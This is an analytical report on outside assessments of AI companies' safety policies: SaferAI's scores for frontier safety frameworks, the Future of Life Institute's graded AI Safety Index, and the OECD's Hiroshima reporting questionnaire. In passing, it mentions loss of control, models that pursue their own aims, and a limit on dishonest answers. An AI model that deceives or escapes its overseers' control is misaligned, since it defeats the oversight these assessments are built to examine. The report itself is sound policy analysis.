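One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. The company could give a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, but it can also meet the criterion by describing a scenario.

Meta gets 75%, the highest score. Its framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent in each area, such as "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale fraud. xAI gets 50%. It gives figures for weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind gets 10%. It refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and expressly declines to set limits for models that pursue their own aims.

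SaferAI averages Meta's good score with its scores on two related criteria, 10% for giving probabilities and 0% for setting a fully numerical limit, which brings it down to 28%. Meta also scores 0% for the process by which it sets its limits. That process counts for a fifth of this part of the rubric, so Meta's result falls to 22%, still the highest of the twelve.

The example shows how demanding the rubric is. A company can describe the outcomes it wants to avoid better than all its competitors and still score under 25%, because SaferAI also looks for the highest probability of each outcome that the company would accept. No company gives one. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability.

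### The results

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
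| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic's policy scored 82% in 2023 against a government's list of good practice for AI, while its framework scored 34% here against what SaferAI thinks a mature high-risk industry would do. Because the standards differ, the lower score is not evidence of decline.

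The companies share several weaknesses. None scores above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, although OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a dedicated workstream for this and called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive". The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. Companies mostly describe their current research on that problem, which may be all they can honestly offer, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

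Some of the best passages are in the frameworks of companies that few people consider leaders. Amazon has the top score for security measures, 74%. Its framework spends nearly three pages on them and even names encryption standards. Naver gets 90% for stating how often it will test its models. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Cohere, which ranks last overall, has the clearest process for deciding which risks matter most. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the highest score.

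Stelling and colleagues see two possible reasons. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or a company that builds less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows what a company could score by copying the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. To calculate it, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any framework achieved on each criterion and combine these scores with the usual weights.

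The part of the rubric on oversight is small enough to work through. It has two criteria of equal weight.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Naver | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee oversees decisions about risk | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Another body outside the board also oversees them | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average | 50% | 45% | 45% | 82.5% |

OpenAI and Naver each have a board committee that can overrule decisions or make the final one. Anthropic has no such committee, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, receives the company's safety reports. A company with both arrangements would score 82.5%, far above any of these three. The other nine companies score 5% or less.

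The overall ceiling is 54%, three times the median. Earlier versions of the paper put it at 51%, and the conclusion of the latest version still gives that figure. The difference comes from risk analysis, where the old ceiling was 28%, the same as OpenAI's score. That would be correct only if OpenAI had the best score on every risk analysis criterion, but Google DeepMind, for example, scores higher on tracking changes in risk outside the company. Combining the best scores raises the risk analysis ceiling to 39% and the overall ceiling to 54%.

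A company that scores 18% can't easily call the ceiling unrealistic, as it might with standards taken from nuclear power, because its competitors have already published the promises that the ceiling is based on. The gap between the ceiling and the median varies by area. In governance the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, probably because board committees, risk officers and internal audits are familiar from banking and aviation but most AI companies haven't promised them. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, so companies have less to copy from one another.

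Still, the figure is probably too high as an estimate of what one company could do. An arrangement that suits Amazon's cloud business may not suit a laboratory with a few hundred staff. Taking the maximum also biases the figure upwards, because it tends to keep scores that were too generous and discard those that were too harsh. And if some of the best passages are promises that were easy to make, the figure reflects what companies are willing to write, which may be more than they are willing to do.

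### What the scores caught when companies rewrote their frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working, so the scorers could apply the same criteria to the old and new texts.

In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August it had dropped the promise of outside tests and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Its scores fell on outside checks, emergency procedures and information sharing.

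Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that helped oversee it, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The threshold for models that speed up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but now refers to "historical rates". Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

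METR's tally of nine elements would miss almost all of these edits, because both versions contain thresholds and conditions for release. A finer rubric is better at detecting them but can't show why a company made them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify a public document while improving its internal practices, or might have learned that an old threshold was badly set. Neither company published reasons that would show which explanation is right. Anthropic did give its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment, and the paper treats that as the better practice even though the commitment became weaker.

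### Why system cards don't count

SaferAI's first ratings used everything companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. The current ratings use only the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for this.

There are three reasons to score only the framework and exclude system cards and other company publications. First, a framework says what a company commits to do in the future, while a system card records what it did for one model. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended tests meant to uncover unknown risks. If its framework doesn't mention them, a scorer can't tell whether the company still runs them or only tried them once. Second, large companies publish more, so counting these documents would unfairly reward volume. Third, system cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

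Those are good reasons to score only the text, particularly now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But this approach also means that two companies with similar frameworks get similar scores even if one publishes detailed test results and the other publishes none. This partly explains why Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind here but below it in the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers much more than frameworks.

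The rule may also become less suitable now that Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap alongside its framework. If a company moves a passage from its framework to another public document, its score falls, even though readers can still read the passage.

### How much the scores can bear

The most serious limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that SaferAI scores whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could earn a high score for clear capability thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model would pass, or promise an outside audit and hire an auditor who knows little about AI. xAI's 50% limit on dishonest answers is clear, and clarity is most of what a reader can judge from the text. The scorers respond that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work, which is true for any outside body.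 A high score is still weaker evidence than a low one, because a low score shows that the company has left safeguards out of its framework, while the commitments behind a high score may be useless.

Even a low score describes only the document. A company may be more careful than its framework suggests, and its lawyers may prefer a less detailed framework because detailed promises create liability. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices that companies should make public, and that the liability is part of what makes a framework worth having. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the score partly a judgment about openness.

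Scores also depend on the scorers' judgment. The paper's appendix appears to preserve an earlier round of scores that differ from those in the main text. For their policies on halting development, Meta scores 75% and OpenAI 25% in the appendix, but both score 50% in the main text. Neither company revised its framework during the assessment, so a scorer most likely reread the same text and reached a different judgment. A careful reader could score either company higher, because Meta's promise covers only models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while OpenAI's doesn't mention withdrawing a model it has already released.

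Such disagreements look large because the scale has no scores between 25%, 50% and 75%. Moving one company by 25 points on this criterion changes its total by only 0.8 points. It was still enough to reverse the order of Meta and OpenAI within risk analysis, where Meta led by 30% to 25% in the appendix but trails by 27% to 28% in the main results. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is large enough to trust, but the one-point gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI and between Meta and Google DeepMind are not.

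Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people would score some passages differently. They discussed the scores until little disagreement remained, rescored frameworks that changed, and published their reasoning so that others could challenge it. Publishing the reasoning is a stronger safeguard than discussion, which hides how far apart the scorers were at the start. The two reviewers also checked scores that they could already see. If two people scored the frameworks without seeing each other's results, readers would have a much better idea of how reliable the method is.

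Another objection is that aviation and nuclear power, the industries used as the benchmark, built their methods over decades, largely by studying accidents, while AI companies are writing rules for abilities that no model may have yet. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say that low scores are natural for such a young field. They want to show how far the frameworks are from what regulators and investors expect in other industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which comes from outside SaferAI, makes a similar comparison. It notes that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk.

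Under this standard, a company loses points for failing to prove that its defences against loss of control are sufficient, which nobody yet knows how to do. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean that it wrote only a third of what it could have, and a newspaper that reports the score like an exam result will mislead its readers. Despite its flaws, the peer ceiling is a better comparison for news reports.

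SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, which then came third. The paper discloses this in footnotes but doesn't describe any precaution, such as having someone outside SaferAI score that framework. SaferAI's advice could explain the result without favouritism, because advisers tend to recommend what they think a good framework should contain. G42 gets 90% for its management risk committee and 90% for annual external audits, and no other company scores as high on either.

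The conflict of interest has little effect on the main findings. Without G42, the median for the remaining eleven companies would still be 18%, and the ceiling would fall by about a point and a half. The conflict matters more for G42's own rank, where the published scores aren't reassuring. The paper scores the company's promise of internal audits at 10%, 25% and 50% on different pages. Even that 40-point gap would change G42's total by only one point, but an organisation that grades its own client should report its scores consistently.

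Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced. They had closed their assessment when version 3.0 came out. Version 2.2 received the only 100% among the 780 scores, for stating how often Anthropic would test its models, and 50% for its policy on pausing. Anyone who wants a score for the current version will have to score it themselves, which the published criteria and weights make possible.

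## Expert panels that grade companies

SaferAI scores only the text of a framework, so its scores don't reflect how well a company tests its models or whether its chatbot harms people. The Future of Life Institute tries to judge companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. The institute's staff gather evidence on test results, accidents, whistleblowing, lobbying and other topics, and outside experts use it to assign letter grades. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and was still the latest on the institute's home page on December 2.

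### From evidence to a grade

In choosing companies, the institute considered their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, on April 11, 2026, and whether they were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Mistral was a new addition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

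The Future of Life Institute then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its current flagship model and whether outsiders take part.
- Current harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (four) uses SaferAI's headings and some of its evidence, but not its scores.
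- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) covers technical openness, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying.

Most of the evidence was already public, but the institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey on April 20. On June 3 it stopped collecting evidence and sent everything to seven reviewers. Four are academics in computer science or related fields: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

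Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives every company a single letter grade, rather than scoring the indicators one by one. Reviewers decide individually how much each indicator should count, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten.

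Written scales define each letter grade for reviewers. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. But the scale for risk assessment combines the quality of a company's tests with how dangerous its models are. An A requires excellent, independently reviewed tests and "no serious harm potential". A company that tested a dangerous model superbly and reported the danger honestly would not fit any of the grades.

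### The results

| | Score | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
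| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The panel could consider conduct that a text rubric would miss. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI's model scored 0.97 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of harmful answers, but the company got a C for current harms, and reviewers cited a lawsuit in which a family blames ChatGPT for a suicide.

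### What rounding to letters does

The institute converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and so on. A reader who does this for Anthropic's six domains, in the order of the table, gets:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score of 2.66 differs from the average of the letter grades because the institute averages exact domain scores, while readers see only letters, each of which covers a range. A C+, for example, covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's six letters could therefore produce any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Each of the nine published scores is higher than the average of that company's letters, as expected if the institute always rounds down.

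Rounding down also affects which companies fail. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives failing grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, xAI and DeepSeek would both get a D- and only Mistral would fail. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+. The full report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+ without rounding up.

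A company can score above zero in a domain where its grade is F. Mistral has five Fs and a D-, and a D- can add at most 0.17 to the total. Since Mistral's total is 0.33, at least one reviewer must have given it a better grade than F in a domain where the table shows an F. The numerical scores are more reliable than the letter grades, although the 0.01-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to rank one above the other.

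### The grades for safety frameworks

On frameworks alone, Anthropic gets a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave the company credit for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the internal safety group, and Google DeepMind for not making clear who decides. Meta did well at describing how harm could come about, but it has not disclosed its thresholds for chemical and biological risks. Several reviewers also objected to weakened pause commitments at all four leading companies.

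The panel read newer texts than SaferAI did for three of these companies: version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, published in April 2026. For OpenAI, the evidence sheet on frameworks lists only the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, although the company had announced its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the cut-off. The sheet includes Anthropic's separate compliance document, so the reviewers had a fuller set of texts for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

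The other four companies have published no framework. Under the written scale, F means "No credible framework", yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in its index in November 2024, seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. In *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) announced for the institute that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind in the second edition. No company scored above a C+ in either of the last two editions.

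Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also dropped. The institute changed the test during this period by adding indicators on major incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel, so these shifts may not all reflect changes in the companies. Reviewers gave xAI an F in current harms partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. Some of xAI's fall may therefore come from an indicator that did not exist in December.

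Small differences of opinion could also explain OpenAI's drop. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain. If two of them had marked OpenAI one step (0.3) higher, its domain score would have risen by 0.12 and its total by 0.02, just enough for a C+.

### Chinese companies and their regulators

American developers usually make voluntary promises, while Chinese developers are more likely to follow government standards or prepare for drafts that may become law. The Future of Life Institute says it isn't obvious which kind of commitment a company is more likely to keep, so its staff give reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain and let them draw their own conclusions.

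The summaries sort the rules by legal force, from national laws through local rules, voluntary standards and drafts to policy speeches. The categories are not entirely clear-cut. A security standard for generative AI, for example, is officially only a recommendation, but regulators refer to it when they decide whether a company has met its binding duties. National regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can suspend a service.

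Without this information, a reviewer might treat a Chinese company's silence as neglect when the company is following a legal requirement. China has substantial rules on current harms, including laws that require labels on AI-generated content and limit the collection of personal data. All three Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment, where reviewers have much less legal compliance to credit because no binding national rule addresses severe risks from the most advanced models.

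It is hard to tell how much the summaries influenced the grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, well above Meta's D-, but their models also did well on benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud had the highest score on HELM Safety. DeepSeek operates under the same national laws and got a D-. The institute tells all three companies, in identical words, that their rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". If that were the main factor, their grades should be closer together.

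### Who answered the survey

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had returned it for every previous edition of the index. The Future of Life Institute published the answers in full.

Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, on which companies publish little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so the survey is one of the few ways other companies can get credit for theirs. This year the institute also asked about financial and other ties between a company and the outside experts who test its models. This is useful because a system card may not show whether a test was done by a paid contractor or an independent laboratory.

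The five companies that answered the survey rank ahead of the four that didn't. Companies with more to show are probably more willing to answer. But answering also helps a company's grade directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers can fill gaps in other domains. When a company doesn't reply, the reviewers can't tell whether it lacks a policy or keeps one private.

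### Mistral's objection

After coming last, Mistral complained that the index penalises its practice of publishing the weights of many of its models, which customers can download and modify. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its customers decide how to deploy a model and can build in the controls they need. It also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors", what is safe for everyone else. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report in French, adds that Mistral thinks the criteria were designed for closed models and says it complies with the EU's AI Act.

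Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told AFP that he had expected more from a European company and that Mistral had ignored repeated requests to fill in the survey. That explains why the institute had less evidence but doesn't address the complaint about the criteria. Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, made a better argument to Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Both cautioned against reading the ranking as a contest between closed and open models, since xAI, whose best models are closed, scores almost as badly as DeepSeek, whose models are open.

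The evidence sheets partly support Mistral's complaint. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that releases its weights will almost inevitably do badly on it. The benchmarks test the model as Mistral ships it, without any filters a customer might add. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, Mistral's model scored 0.40.

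But Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, which scored 0.94 on the same benchmark, the highest of the eight models with results. Open weights therefore don't explain Mistral's low score. They explain even less about governance, because any company can publish a whistleblowing policy. Mistral has a stronger defence on frameworks, because as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice it may have sent officials a framework that the public can't read. Its F in that domain could then be an unfair judgment of its precautions.

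Other companies have mostly not commented on the grades. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered the previous edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other six companies did not immediately respond.

### How much weight the panel's judgment can bear

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank about companies whose staff they meet at conferences or that they depend on for access to models. But readers can't tell from a C alone whether everyone chose a C or half the panel chose an A- and the other half a D-. The report quotes some disagreements. On whistleblowing, for instance, some reviewers found almost nothing to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. The institute could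 publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

Letting reviewers choose their own weights makes this problem worse. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between using experts' judgment and treating companies consistently, and the new indicator on military use illustrates it. Reviewers explicitly counted military work against only one company, Anthropic, which forbids the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the evidence sheets, Mistral earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence, and its chief executive says that choices about deployment are "not our business". The reviewers may have taken that into account without saying so, but nobody outside the panel can check. A fixed rubric would at least have required them to apply the indicator to every company.

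The reviewers also have to accept what companies report about themselves. The institute acknowledges this, and it left out some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. News reports and lawsuits sometimes correct these accounts, but mostly for large companies that journalists watch closely, so a small developer with a poor safety record may escape notice.

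The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for AI regulation. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in the United States, and Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that he wanted a regulator to approve AI models before sale. The institute had earlier recruited celebrities and politicians to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. With even weights it would count for less than 2% of the total, but a company can reasonably object to losing marks for not joining its assessor's campaign.

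Outside reviewers only partly protect against this, because the institute picks the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. Axios notes that several panellists share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Some of the evidence is also less neutral than it should be. The reviewers' sheet on existential safety includes the claim that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", a judgment reviewers should have been left to make themselves.

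These leanings probably affect the level of the grades more than the order. Some readers may think the existential safety domain reflects the institute's own priorities. Without it, the published scores and letters put Anthropic's average for the other five domains between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- instead of a C+, and the top four companies stay in the same order. The grades also show no sign of favouritism towards the institute's supporters. xAI, whose founder Elon Musk backed the institute in its early years, got an F.

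The best safeguard is that the institute publishes the evidence sheets the reviewers used, with page numbers and links for much of the material, so readers can check the report's claims. For example, the report says that no company ran human uplift trials for the flagship models in the index. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The sheet on Google DeepMind mentions preliminary results from such a trial in a laboratory, but those results come from a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The claim is correct as worded, though someone who read only the report might conclude that Google DeepMind had never taken part in such a trial. Another organisation could also give the same sheets to a panel with different views and publish both sets of grades.

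## Reports that companies submit voluntarily

The Future of Life Institute emails companies a survey, and its reviewers grade them partly on their answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum for mostly wealthy democracies, runs a government-backed questionnaire called the Hiroshima reporting framework. Companies and other organisations describe how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes their answers without grading them. Researchers at Stanford University also invite companies to report on themselves for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and they score the results.

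### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in May 2023. That December their ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in March 2024 they decided to monitor its use with the OECD's help. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for two American non-profits, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The monitoring questionnaire for companies opened in February 2025.

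The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

| Section | Questions | An example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation defines and classifies risks |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
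| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about a system's abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it records how it dealt with incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 4 | What safety research it supports |
| Human and global interests | 4 | What it does for digital literacy |

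Nearly all the questions are open-ended, with a text box for the answer. Some boxes cover several questions, so a company can fill one in without answering them all. For example, one box covers whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risk, whether outsiders can report incidents to it, and whether it rewards people who do.

According to the questions and answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they don't assess the substance of its answers. The OECD goes further in a disclaimer on the page where it now lists the reports, stating that it does not review, screen, verify or redact them before publication. It also states that a listing is not an endorsement and does not certify that a company complies with the code.

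The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its report. But if nobody at the OECD compares the reports with what organisations do, the evidence for removal must come from others, such as a monitoring body or a journalist.

### The OECD's digest of the first round

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and a twentieth at the end of May. In September it released *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a digest of all twenty. The total on the framework's current web page is 25, including five reports published after the digest.

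The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten findings. Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds. Consumer-facing companies publish system cards, while companies that sell to other businesses mostly inform clients through contracts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but only some larger firms are trying out watermarks and similar tools. A few organisations are exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had helped their technical, legal and executive staff work out who was responsible for what.

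These findings describe groups of organisations and include no rankings. They show roughly how common a practice is among the participants, but not whether it works or whether a particular company does it well. Hersey (2025), an outside reader, found in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure, and that many companies looked to European law when designing their governance.

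The OECD was less careful when it announced the digest. It opened its press release by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD, 2025). It could not know this from answers it had not verified. "Developers report taking steps" would have been accurate. Any official digest of self-reports carries this risk, because readers may take the publisher's authority as support for the companies' claims.

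### Why the first reports are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society groups and companies.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined those with material on specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems. The other ten mixed the two roles or took another approach. A reader comparing how two companies test for dangerous abilities may therefore find a general policy in one report and the results for a single model in the other.

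A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Some organisations used them to add detail, but others gave a link in place of an answer. Since a linked page may change, a monitor has to save it along with the report. About a third of the reports also referred readers to earlier answers in the same document.

Even companies' direct answers were often vague. Most organisations didn't distinguish measures they had introduced from ones they were planning or piloting. They described tests in which staff or outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not what it does. For example, a company can correctly answer a question about privacy by saying that it has a privacy policy.

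The developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail in their reports. Some leading model developers referred to safety frameworks and system cards they had already published, and were vague about how the policies work in practice. Such reports add little for a monitor that already collects those documents. Reports from telecoms operators, software firms and other businesses are more useful because these companies publish less about AI elsewhere.

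The loose format brought in a wide range of participants. The 24 organisations came from eight countries, with nine from Japan and seven from the United States, and three had fewer than ten staff. OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea both filed reports, and a questionnaire tailored to OpenAI would have made little sense to the school. Even with the loose format, TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

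The counts of pages and approaches are the most reliable part of the study, because anyone can check them against the published reports. The survey is weaker because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness in the wider industry is probably lower, since people on AI policy mailing lists are more likely than most to have heard of it.

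Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one of the authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study is still fairly critical of large developers' reports.

### The argument over ranking

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, asked participants what they thought of the process. In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participating organisations, mostly the people who had drafted the reports. Seven of the 11 were Japanese companies, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Anthropic was among the eight organisations they could not interview.

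The companies wrote for different readers, which helps explain why the reports differ so much in length and detail. Some wanted to impress international bodies or regulators, while others were addressing business customers, the public or their own employees. Many interviewees said the purpose of some questions was unclear and that they didn't know how much detail to give. But some thought the vagueness was useful, because a broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let the framework cover newer technology such as AI agents.

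In June, most of the interviewees met officials and academics at the University of Tokyo. Ema and colleagues showed them criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly to ranking. According to the OECD, participants feared that rankings would penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. For example, a company that admits its tests missed a problem could rank below one that leaves the problem out.

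Ema and colleagues largely accepted this. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, and warned that companies would write their reports to score well. They preferred to treat a report as a contribution that deserves credit in itself, and to leave audits to separate schemes.

The objection deserves some weight because the scheme depends on companies' goodwill, but it comes from the organisations that would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If readers can't tell strong practices from weak ones, a company with strong practices gains little by reporting. Companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

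The OECD can stay neutral and leave others to score the reports it publishes. Ranking also seems unlikely to drive all companies away, since seven, including Google and OpenAI, sent reports for the 2025 edition of the Stanford index, which publishes scores for each of them.

### Version 2.0 and who has used it

The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in Paris on May 28, 2026, with smaller companies particularly in mind (OECD, 2026). Participants in the first round had asked for drop-down menus and separate modules for different kinds of organisation, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. V2.0 comes close to this by having organisations first state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them, and by marking each question with the roles it suits. Many questions offer boxes to tick, followed by space for an explanation.

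Some of the new questions are closely related to safety frameworks. A company can tick a box to report that it has capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It must then explain how it decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and a note refers to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. Another required question is about who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. A monitor could compare that answer with the company's framework and ask about any differences.

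The boxes also let a monitor count, for example, how many model developers report using independent testers, which was difficult when each company wrote an essay. But a company ticks the same box for independent testing whether the tester spent an afternoon or six months with the model. And because the questions changed, many answers from 2025 won't be directly comparable with those from 2026. Bogen and colleagues had recommended keeping a stable core of questions and updating the rest.

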